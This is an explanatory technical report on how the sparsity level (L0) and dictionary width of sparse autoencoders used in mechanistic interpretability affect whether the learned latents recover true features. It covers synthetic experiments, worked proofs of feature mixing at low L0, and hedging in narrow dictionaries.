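# Choosing the sparsity level and dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder

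## What is chosen when a sparse autoencoder is set up, and why does training not settle it?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use it because these directions are often easier to understand than the larger network's own units. Whoever trains a sparse autoencoder must choose how many directions the list contains and how many can be used at once, because training does not determine either number. Both choices affect what the directions come to represent.

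### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of $d$ numbers, called an activation, where $d$ is 768 in GPT-2 small and larger in most other models. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) suggests that the activation for the token "Canada" might be a sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Each of these properties is a feature. Researchers usually model each feature as a fixed direction in activation space, and an activation as the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this linear model as an approximation that holds only in some settings.

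Sparse autoencoders are needed because features don't each have their own neuron. In the one-layer model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others, and reading one feature also picks up some of those it overlaps with.

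*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Reading a positive $h$ as the first feature, a negative $h$ as the second and zero as neither gives the wrong answer only when both features are present and cancel. If each occurs independently with probability $p$, that happens with probability $p^2$, or once in 10,000 inputs when $p$ is 0.01. Sharing therefore causes few errors as long as features are rare. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, partly because neurons can respond to mixtures of features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

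### The autoencoder and its two numbers

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo superposition. It takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It produces a vector $a$ with one entry for each hidden unit, or latent. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these entries to zero and leaves none negative. The right-hand equation is the decoder. Each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction of $x$. The vectors $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets.

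The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ make up the dictionary, and the number of columns, $m$, is its width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) went up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The other number, L0, is the average number of nonzero entries in $a$ per input. Ideally, "Canada" activates four latents, one for each property, and leaves the thousands of others at zero.

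Much of the literature uses "feature" both for the properties a network represents and for the units an autoencoder learns. This report calls the learned units "latents" because it is uncertain whether they match the network's features.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise a loss, averaged over a very large sample of activations (8 billion of them in the work of Bricken and colleagues):

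$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(a).$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. $S$ is a penalty on activity, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. Many designs add a small extra term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

### How each design sets L0

The original design uses the L1 penalty, in which $S(a)$ is the sum of the latents' values. Gradient descent can minimise this penalty, but it penalises large values as well as frequent activity, so the latents that do fire are too weak. Training can also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making fewer latents fire, by halving every latent's value and doubling every decoder column, so trainers usually hold the columns at length one.

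In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues introduced JumpReLU, a design that gives each latent a learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The penalty directly counts the active latents. This count does not change when a threshold moves slightly, so it has no usable gradient on a single input. The method therefore estimates how the average loss would change, using the inputs whose values are close to the threshold.

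With either penalty, L0 depends on $\lambda$ and can't be set directly, so the trainer has to search for the coefficient that gives the L0 they want. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) reports JumpReLU coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 for roughly 16, 32 and 64 active latents on GPT-2 small. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, the coefficients for the same three targets were 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001. The L0 that a given $\lambda$ produces on one model is therefore a poor guide to the L0 it will produce on another. For Google's newer collection of autoencoders, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) penalises the squared difference between the count and a chosen target instead of the count itself, which steers training towards that target.

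TopK designs have no sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and zeroes the rest, so L0 is $k$ by construction and the main loss is reconstruction error alone. Every token therefore gets the same number of latents, however much there is to represent. BatchTopK instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ inputs, which fixes the average at $k$ but lets individual inputs vary. Bussmann and colleagues saw only one active latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces this batch-wide selection, so the result for one input no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

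These designs differ considerably in convenience, but in all of them a person still chooses the number that controls sparsity, whether $k$, a target or $\lambda$.

### Why the loss has no preferred setting

Training at many settings and keeping the one with the lowest loss does not settle the choice of sparsity level and dictionary size, and the reason depends on which part of the loss you compare.

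Minimising reconstruction error alone favours more active latents. For example, a dictionary containing every coordinate axis of the $d$-dimensional activation space and its opposite has $2d$ latents. It reproduces every activation exactly with at most $d$ of them active, since any number is its positive part minus its negative part. But this dictionary is useless because it just copies the network's own neurons. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$, the number of active latents, approaches $d$.

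Error also favours width. An autoencoder with one additional latent can copy a narrower one and leave the newcomer silent, so the best achievable error can only stay level or fall as the dictionary grows. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 autoencoders shows both pressures:

$$L(m,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln m - 0.042\ln k\,\ln m} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

The first term falls with $m$ at every $k$. Once the dictionary has more than about 500 latents, both terms fall with $k$ too. At $k = 32$, doubling the width takes about 11 percent off the first term, and the next doubling does the same. The fit holds only while $k$ is small compared with $d$, but within that range it has no minimum to find. (Gao and colleagues also caution against comparing errors across widths at all, because a wider dictionary is a looser bottleneck and reaches a low error more easily.)

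A penalty on activity looks as though it should supply the missing counterweight. It does produce a definite L0, but only once somebody has chosen $\lambda$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues work out how the average loss responds when the threshold $\theta_i$ of latent $i$ moves:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i).$$

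Here $\pi_i$ is the latent's value before thresholding, $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often that value falls right at the threshold, and $I_i$ is roughly how much the squared error would increase if the latent were set to zero on such an input. The threshold stops moving where this increase equals $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is the penalty, in units of squared error, for each active latent. Training finds a good dictionary for a given $\lambda$, but the activations don't determine what $\lambda$ should be.

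Comparing final losses across different values of $\lambda$ does not help either. Each value defines a different loss, and because the penalty is never negative, the smallest $\lambda$ always gives the lowest achievable total. Choosing $\lambda$ by the lowest loss would therefore set it to zero, again leaving reconstruction as the only objective.

One could instead hold the error fixed and minimize L0, but the solution to that problem is bad. The activation at "Canada" can be rebuilt from four latents, or from a single latent whose direction is the sum of the four. Using the single latent lowers L0 on that input from four to one and adds one dictionary entry. The same substitution works for every other combination of features that occurs. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, describe the extreme case, where L0 is 1 and the dictionary has one latent for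 every data point. For GPT-2 reading sequences of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, they put the width at $50{,}257^{128}$, a number with 602 digits. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, infinitely wide with $k = 1$, as "completely structure-less and uninteresting" despite its perfect reconstruction. It is a lookup table whose entries for "Canada" and "Mexico" have nothing in common, so it doesn't represent the fact that both are countries in North America.

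Real training runs stay far from both extremes, because memory and computing time limit the width and everyone keeps L0 well below $d$. These limits are only practical, though, and a budget that allowed twice the width would not make the wider dictionary truer.

### The sparsity-reconstruction curve

Researchers instead train a series of autoencoders at different L0 values and plot reconstruction error against L0. The curve slopes downward, so no point on it is better than another on both sparsity and error. The plot is therefore used to compare designs. If one design's curve lies below another's, it reconstructs better at the same sparsity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued for JumpReLU this way, using autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on several layers of the model Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU's error was consistently lower than that of Gated autoencoders, an earlier design, and at least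 as low as that of TopK.

These plots are a reasonable way to compare how well two designs reconstruct at the same L0, but they don't show what L0 should be. Even so, researchers have come to treat any point on the curve as legitimate provided L0 is fairly low. Barez and colleagues find that values of $k$ between 32 and 150 are commonly reported. For selected layers of each model, the Gemma Scope 2 release offers residual-stream autoencoders (trained on the running total that passes from layer to layer) at four widths from 16,000 to a million and at L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a download page for part of that release, generally recommends a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60, but adds that the best choice may depend on the use. That advice is sensible if the right L0 depends on the purpose, as the scale of a map does. But the two recommended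 widths differ by a factor of four, and the page gives no reason to think that dictionaries of those sizes describe the same set of features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reject the practice of judging sparse autoencoders by the sparsity-reconstruction curve. They argue that L0 has a correct value and that most autoencoders in use fall below it. When L0 is too low, they say, a dictionary of wrong directions can score better on the curve than the correct dictionary.

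### Three meanings of a correct setting

Whether a setting can be wrong depends on what would make it right, and the literature contains three different standards.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call a setting correct if it leads to latents that match the features from which the activations were built. This standard, recovery, is the most demanding one, and it assumes that such features exist. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They did not take a side, although they thought it telling that similar latents appeared in two separately trained models.

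Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the dictionary and the latent values as a message from which someone else can rebuild the activations to within a stated error, and they prefer the settings that make this message shortest. This usually rules out a lookup table, because naming one entry out of an enormous number takes a long message. The standard needs no assumption about true features, and the researchers expressly do not guarantee that the latents they select are the factors that generated the data.

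For many users, the correct setting is the one that gives useful latents, meaning latents that detect a concept or that change a model's behaviour predictably when turned up. A common measure is sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents predict a labelled property of the text, such as its language or sentiment. Gao and colleagues used the single best latent for each of 61 such tasks. In their experiments on GPT-2 small, a larger L0 improved the probing scores, up to a point, but made the latents harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens. There may therefore be no single best setting even for one network, since someone who needs detectors would choose differently from someone who needs short explanations.

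The standards could still agree in practice. If a network did build its activations from a few sparse features, the dictionary of those features might well be both compact and useful, but this is not guaranteed. Shi and colleagues distinguish three claims: that a method has recovered the right directions, that its reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour, and that the network actually uses the directions. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present latents as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features.

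Anyone can compute message length and probing scores on a real language model, but testing recovery requires synthetic data, because nobody has a list of a trained model's features to check against. The experimenter invents a set of feature directions, decides how often each feature occurs and which ones tend to occur together, and adds up the active directions to make artificial activations. The experimenter then knows the true L0, which is the average number of features active on an input. For example, if there are five features and each occurs on 40 percent of inputs, the true L0 is 2. The experimenter can also build a ground-truth autoencoder by hand, with the invented directions as its decoder columns, and compare any trained autoencoder with it latent by latent. Bricken and colleagues, who looked for a single measure of success on real activations and found none that satisfied them,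 called toy models of this kind "crucial" to their early progress.

Researchers know the true features of synthetic activations because they construct them as sums of fixed directions. Whether a language model's activations have this structure is still a hypothesis. The main experiments of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also make the directions perpendicular to one another, which removes superposition. A setting that corrupts the latents under such easy conditions is hard to trust elsewhere, but perfect recovery is much weaker evidence that a setting will work on a real network, whose features may overlap, bend or not exist as separate things.

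## What goes wrong when too few or too many latents may fire?

An autoencoder whose L0 is too low cannot represent every feature in an activation. In experiments that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, training with too low an L0 produced wrong directions in the dictionary, rather than only leaving out the weakest features. Latents took in parts of features that tend to occur together and subtracted parts of features that tend not to. An L0 above the true value also produced wrong directions, but it left many latents intact.

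### Five features

The smallest experiment uses five perpendicular features in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature is active on 40 percent of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, $f_0$, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders on these activations. With L0 at 2, the autoencoder learned all five directions. They then trained another with L0 at 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per input. In a batch of 500 inputs, this autoencoder keeps the 900 largest values while about 1,000 features are active, so roughly one active feature in ten gets no latent. They started its training from the correct dictionary, so any departure from it would come from the loss and not from an unlucky start.

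The dictionary did change. The latents for $f_1$ to $f_4$ each gained a positive component of $f_0$ and no component of one another. When the researchers changed the correlation to −0.4, the component of $f_0$ in these latents was negative instead. Across correlations from −0.5 to 0.5, stronger correlation in either direction caused more mixing, and there was no mixing at zero correlation.

Mixing also grew as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7. Below that, the latents resembled the features so little that the researchers could not measure mixing systematically. The pattern also appeared when they let the feature directions overlap slightly, as they would in superposition, although they had to use an L0 of 1.9 because 1.8 did too much damage.

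The negative parts may be the more serious problem for language models, because most pairs of concepts rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of the "Harry Potter" feature. Turning up that latent to steer a model would then also push the model's activations away from Harry Potter, and the reverse of a feature direction may not correspond to any concept.

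### Fifty features

The larger experiment has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with randomly generated correlations among them. The most frequent feature has a firing probability of 34.5 percent, and the probabilities fall in equal steps to 5 percent for the rarest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11. (The stated probabilities add up to only 9.9, so their method of generating correlated features presumably raises the rates a little.)

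When an autoencoder was trained with an L0 of 11, every latent matched a feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst affected. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct. In general, the dictionary got worse the further L0 was from 11.

Anyone who has to guess the setting would benefit from knowing whether guessing too low does more damage than guessing too high. Settings of 5 and 18 miss the true value of 11 by similar amounts, but 5 spoiled the whole dictionary and 18 spoiled only part of it. However, 5 is further from 11 as a ratio, and three settings of one synthetic model are too few to show how the damage compares in general.

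### The correct dictionary loses on the curve

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso investigated why training abandons the correct features by comparing the autoencoder they had trained at an L0 of 5 with a ground-truth autoencoder restricted to the same L0. On 100,000 synthetic activations, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the ground-truth autoencoder.

The second figure arises because an average input has 11 active features, but the ground-truth autoencoder can represent only five of them. It reconstructs those five exactly and omits the other six, each of which adds about 0.8 to the reconstruction error. The trained autoencoder's latents are all wrong, but each one combines parts of several features that are likely to be present, so five of them capture more of the activation than five correct latents do.

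The researchers then plotted the sparsity-reconstruction curve for the trained and ground-truth autoencoders. For the ground-truth autoencoder, they kept the dictionary fixed and changed only the number of latents allowed to fire. The trained autoencoders had lower error than the ground-truth one at every L0 they tested below 11, even at an L0 of 1, where the trained latents were almost unrelated to the true features.

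This undermines the usual way of comparing designs. If a training method that always found the true features were tested at an L0 below the true value, its reconstruction error would be higher than that of a method that mixes features, and a reader comparing their curves would reject the better method. The curves still measure reconstruction, and the problem does not arise at or above the true L0. But nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so nobody can tell which part of a published curve is reliable evidence about features.

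Reconstruction and recovery also disagree at a much larger scale. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a synthetic model with 16,384 overlapping features in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. They trained several autoencoder designs on it at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the input best, but their latents matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train each nested portion of the dictionary to reconstruct the input by itself, matched the features best but reconstructed poorly.

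Two further tests in that benchmark suggest that the extra reconstruction comes from exploiting regularities other than the features themselves. When the researchers squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, Matching Pursuit reconstructed better but matched the features less well. When they strengthened the correlations between features, reconstruction improved but the latents became slightly less accurate as detectors. These results can't be attributed to L0 alone, since the autoencoders had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, but they show that the ranking problem is not limited to a model with 50 features.

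### A proof with two features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that a low L0 favors latents that mix features. Their first proof concerns two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and an autoencoder with two latents, only one of which may fire on any input. The autoencoder has no biases and its weights are tied, meaning each latent uses the same direction to read the activation and to rebuild it. A latent with direction $l$ therefore reconstructs an activation $x$ as $(l \cdot x)\,l$.

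In their worked example, $f_1$ occurs alone on 40 percent of inputs, both features occur on another 40 percent, and neither occurs on the remaining 20 percent. Every active feature has strength 1. The true L0 is $0.4 + 2 \times 0.4 = 1.2$, slightly more than the one latent allowed.

With the correct latents, $f_1$ and $f_2$, the autoencoder reconstructs $f_1$ perfectly when only $f_1$ is present. When both are present, it has to omit one, which gives an error of 1. The average loss is $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$.

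Now tilt the first latent towards $f_2$ and leave the second alone:

$$l_1 = \frac{\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}}, \qquad l_2 = f_2.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the correct latent, and smaller values mix in more of $f_2$. As long as the first latent is the one that fires, the errors on the two kinds of input are

$$\text{error}(f_1) = \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}, \qquad \text{error}(f_1 + f_2) = \frac{(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}.$$

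At $\alpha = 0.6$, the error on $f_1$ alone rises from 0 to 0.308, but the error on the pair falls from 1 to 0.077. The average is $0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 = 0.154$, well under half the loss of the correct dictionary. This is close to the minimum for this kind of tilt, which is about 0.153 at an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.62.

The latents $f_1$ and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ do better still, reducing the loss to zero. The proof keeps the second latent fixed at $f_2$, which is useless in this example because $f_2$ never occurs alone. With the new pair, when $f_1$ is alone, the first latent's pre-activation is 1 and the second's is about 0.71, so the first fires and reconstructs the input exactly. When both features are present, the pre-activations are 1 and $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41), so the second fires, and $\sqrt{2}$ times its direction is exactly $f_1 + f_2$.

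So the best autoencoder at this L0 doesn't have the correct latents, which agrees with the theorem. But the loss is lowest when each combination of features has its own latent, as in the lookup table that results from pushing L0 down to 1, not when the correct latents are slightly blurred. Two latents are enough here only because the features occur in just two patterns, at fixed strengths. If $f_2$ also occurred alone, the autoencoder would need a third latent to reach zero loss.

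The example also shows that whether a dictionary is correct depends on the standard used. Since $f_2$ never appears without $f_1$, we can't tell from the activations whether they were built from $f_1$ and $f_2$ or from $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$. The second description accounts for every input and needs fewer active latents, 0.8 on average instead of 1.2. It is wrong only if the goal is to recover the features the experimenter happened to use to build the data.

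### From two features to many

The second theorem of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso covers any number of perpendicular features, again with tied weights and no biases. It uses the TopK rule, with $K$ latents firing on each input. The proof starts from the correct dictionary and tilts one latent, $i$, slightly towards another feature, $f_j$:

$$l_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}}.$$

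Consider the inputs on which latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is active, but latent $j$ misses the cut. Call this event $A$, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features. The reconstruction omits feature $j$, so before the tilt the error is $m_j^2$. After the tilt, latent $i$ supplies a little of the missing feature, and the error becomes

$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2},$$

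which falls at a rate of $2 m_i m_j$ as $\varepsilon$ rises from zero. The tilt does harm on other inputs, for example where latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is absent. But that harm grows only with $\varepsilon^2$, so for a small enough tilt it is negligible beside the gain. The slope of the average loss at the correct dictionary is therefore

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon = 0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A].$$

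Strengths are positive, so the slope is negative if event $A$ ever happens. The correct dictionary is then not a local minimum, and gradient descent will move away from it. This is stronger than the first theorem, which shows only that some better dictionary exists, possibly one that training would never reach.

The theorem applies when some inputs have more than $K$ active features, which can happen even when $K$ equals the true L0, because the true L0 is an average. If the five features in the small experiment were independent, about 32 percent of inputs would have three or more active, so a TopK autoencoder with $K$ at the true L0 of 2 would meet the theorem's condition and should mix features. BatchTopK largely avoids this because its number of active latents can vary from input to input. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a low L0 causes mixing, but it does not show that setting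 $K$ to the true L0 prevents mixing when every input gets the same number of latents.

### What the theorem leaves unexplained

The theorem also doesn't fully match the experiments. Its slope is always negative, so it predicts that latents take on positive parts of other features, but in the five-feature experiment the mixing was negative when the correlation was negative, and there was none when the correlation was zero.

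The quantity $\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$ is positive because it is the average of a product of two positive numbers. Negative correlation can make event $A$ rarer, which weakens the pressure to mix features, but it cannot reverse that pressure. This contradicts Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comment after their proof, which says that only co-occurrence is necessary and that correlation determines the sign of this quantity, so anti-correlated features should mix negatively.

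A likely explanation is the decoder bias, which the theorem leaves out and the trained autoencoders have. This is an inference, not something that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show. Write $a_i$ for the value of latent $i$, which is zero when it is silent, and $r_j$ for the amount of feature $j$ missing from the reconstruction. Without a bias, the slope in the theorem is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[a_i r_j]$, which can't be positive. A bias adds a constant amount $b_j$ of feature $j$ to every reconstruction, and tilting latent $i$ can then reduce only the error that this constant leaves behind. In the simplest case, training sets $b_j$ to the average of $r_j$, and the slope becomes

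$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[a_i (r_j - b_j)\big] = -2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, r_j).$$

The product is now a covariance, which can have either sign. If feature $j$ tends to be missing when latent $i$ fires, a positive tilt helps. If it tends to be missing when latent $i$ is silent, the bias adds too much of it on inputs where latent $i$ fires, and a negative tilt corrects for that. If the feature's absence is unrelated to whether latent $i$ fires, the bias already provides the best constant correction, so tilting in either direction doesn't help.

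An experiment by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, fits this account. They trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two independent features, one active on 25 percent of inputs and the other on 20 percent. The latent learned the first feature with no trace of the second. The decoder bias included the second feature with a magnitude of 0.2, exactly its average. In the formula, the average product is $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$, and the bias term subtracts an equal amount, so the slope is zero.

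The account also predicts the correct sign of the mixing when the two features are correlated. Chanin and colleagues made the second feature active on 20 percent of inputs with the first feature and 10 percent of inputs without it, then swapped the two rates. The covariance is about +0.019 in the first case and −0.019 in the second. With a low sparsity penalty, the latent mixed in some of the second feature with the same sign as the covariance. The formula without a bias would predict positive mixing in both cases.

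The selection rule also matters. BatchTopK in effect applies one threshold across a large batch, so if two features are independent, whether one latent fires has almost no bearing on whether the other feature is left out. TopK makes latents compete for places on each input. A feature is then more likely to lose its place when another feature is active, which creates a positive covariance between features that are actually independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK separately but expect their BatchTopK results to hold for it too. If this reasoning is right, a low L0 would still do harm with TopK, but the sign of the mixing might not match the sign of the correlation as neatly.

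The bias also complicates the comparison of errors at an L0 of 5, because the ground-truth autoencoder's biases are fixed at zero and the trained one's are not. If the features fire with strengths near 1, adding the best bias to the ground-truth autoencoder would, by a rough estimate, reduce the 2.15 difference in error by about 0.8. Most of the trained autoencoder's advantage would still come from its mixed latents.

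None of this justifies a low L0 in practice. It narrows the claim from features that merely occur together to features that are correlated, and in language most features probably have some correlation with many others. It also applies only to small changes to the correct dictionary. A dictionary that combines features and is far from the correct one may still have a lower loss, even when the features are independent.

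### When signs are random

Older work on dictionary learning, the branch of signal processing from which sparse autoencoders descend, was more favourable to low sparsity settings. Schnass (2013), in *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, studied the dictionary that gives the lowest average error when each signal may use at most $S$ entries. K-SVD is a widely used algorithm for finding such dictionaries.

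Schnass anticipated the theorem about low L0 in an example. Each signal is the sum of two perpendicular directions with equal strengths and random signs, and the learner may use only one dictionary entry per signal. Starting from the true dictionary, Schnass tilts one entry slightly towards another, almost exactly as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do. This improves the fit, so the true dictionary is not a local optimum.

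The main theorem shows that this failure depends on the strengths being equal. Suppose the directions in a signal have different strengths, assigned at random and with random signs. If the directions are perpendicular, the true dictionary is a local optimum as long as the $S$-th largest strength is greater than the next one, even when the signal contains many more than $S$ directions. Schnass proves a similar result for certain dictionaries with overlapping directions, under a stricter condition on the strengths.

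The difference comes from the random signs, which make a product of two strengths as likely to be negative as positive. Its average is therefore zero, and the first-order gain from tilting an entry disappears. The bias appears to have the same effect in an autoencoder. Schnass's model also has no correlations, because every assignment of strengths to directions is equally likely. Neither assumption suits a language model, because researchers usually treat its features as present in positive amounts, and many of them are surely correlated. But the theorem does show that a limit below the true L0 is not harmful by itself. The harm also requires some statistical relation between the features.

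### Moving L0 during training

If a low L0 pulls the dictionary away from the true features, raising L0 later might bring it back to them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on the 50-feature model by training one autoencoder with L0 starting at 20 and another with L0 starting at 2. In both, L0 moved steadily to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 training steps and stayed there for the last 5,000.

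The autoencoder that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. The researchers suggest that the mixtures learned at a low L0 form a local minimum that gradient descent cannot easily escape, even when a better dictionary becomes available.

That is plausible, but the experiment does not settle it. The second autoencoder spent only 5,000 steps at the right L0, so it may have been recovering slowly. The two starting points were also not equally far off, since 20 is less than twice the true value and 2 is less than a fifth of it. Starting at 8 or 9 might have done far less lasting damage.

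Schnass (2018), in *Dictionary learning*, ran a similar experiment on synthetic signals and reached the opposite recommendation. Each signal combined 4, 6 or 8 of 192 directions, with an average of 6, except for the 5 percent that were pure noise. The algorithm replaced near-duplicate entries, and it recovered every direction whether it could use 4, 6 or 8 entries per signal. It needed about 30 passes with 4 entries, 65 with 6 and 75 with 8.

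The low setting was slightly less precise. The average distance between a learned entry and the true direction was 0.032 with 4 entries, 0.026 with 6 and 0.025 with 8. Schnass therefore suggests starting low, for speed, and slowly raising the number to the average.

The two recommendations probably conflict because the data differ. Schnass again used random signs and no correlations, which removes the pressure to mix features. The lowest setting was also two-thirds of the average, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started at less than a fifth, and the algorithms were different. For language models, it is more realistic to assume that features are positive and correlated, so it is safer to approach an unknown L0 from above. But that advice is based on only one pair of starting points in one synthetic model.

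### Too many active latents

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show by experiment, but do not prove, that setting L0 above the true value is harmful. They attribute the harm to "degenerate solutions" that also mix features. The mechanism must be different from the one at low L0, because the correct dictionary no longer has a higher error than incorrect ones. If 18 latents may fire and 11 features are active, the correct dictionary can represent every feature and leave the rest of the latents inactive.

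Schnass explains why training can still go wrong. Suppose every signal contains exactly $S$ directions, without noise, and the learner may use $S + 1$ entries. If the learner replaces two of the correct entries with two different mixtures of them, a signal that contained only one of the original directions now needs both mixtures. That takes one extra entry, which the learner is allowed. Every reconstruction is still exact, so the correct dictionary and many wrong ones have the same loss.

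Schnass allows negative coefficients, but an autoencoder's latents cannot be negative, which rules out some of these mixtures. Others remain possible, because if both original directions lie between the two replacements, positive amounts of the replacements can still rebuild either original. An autoencoder that lets more latents fire than it needs could therefore have the same problem, although Schnass did not study autoencoders and nobody has shown that these are the mixtures that appeared at an L0 of 18.

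This would explain why a high L0 does less damage than a low one and is easier to undo. At a low L0, wrong latents give a lower loss than correct ones, while at a high L0 they can give an equally low loss, so some latents may end up correct and others not. When L0 is then lowered to the true value, the mixtures need more latents than are allowed to fire, so their error rises and the correct dictionary begins to give the lower loss. Noise could make a high L0 more harmful, since spare latents can then lower the error by fitting the noise.

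In the larger synthetic benchmark, where the features overlap, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that raising L0 increased the latents' recall and lowered their precision. Recall is the share of a feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, and precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present. No design produced near-perfect detectors at any L0. The best, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88, whereas ordinary classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

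Those autoencoders had one latent for every four features. In the 50-feature experiment, where an autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature, the researchers could match the width to the number of features because they had chosen that number.

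## What goes wrong when the dictionary is too small or too large?

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so nobody can set the dictionary's width to match. If the dictionary is too small, its latents mix correlated features, a problem that Chanin and colleagues call hedging. If it is larger, general latents split into narrower ones and stop firing on some inputs they should detect. Reducing one problem tends to worsen the other, and the best L0 also changes with the width. There may be no right width, because some properties that a network represents seem to vary continuously.

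### Hedging in a narrow dictionary

A narrow dictionary causes damage similar to that caused by a low L0. Some features have no latent of their own, and the latents for other features partly represent them. At a low L0, a feature may have its own latent, but too few latents can fire at once.

The simplest case is a dictionary with one latent and activations with two perpendicular features of strength 1. The parent feature, $f_1$, occurs alone on 30 percent of inputs. The child feature, $f_2$, occurs only alongside the parent, on another 10 percent. Suppose the latent uses one direction both to read and to rebuild the activation, and that this direction is tilted from $f_1$ towards $f_2$ by an angle $\theta$. The squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ when the parent is alone and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ when both are present, so the average is

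$$E(\theta) = 0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

A latent that matches the parent exactly has $\theta = 0$ and an average error of 0.1. The error is lowest, at 0.07, when $\theta$ is about 17 degrees. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the child usually occurs with the parent, the best angle is about 40 degrees, which makes the latent an almost equal mixture of the two features. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for both sets of probabilities and found the minimum between the two features in both cases. Adding an L1 penalty did not move the minimum.

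Autoencoders trained with a single latent learned a mixture of the parent and child features. When the child occurred on a fifth of the parent's inputs and nowhere else, the latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent. The encoder and decoder contained the same mixture.

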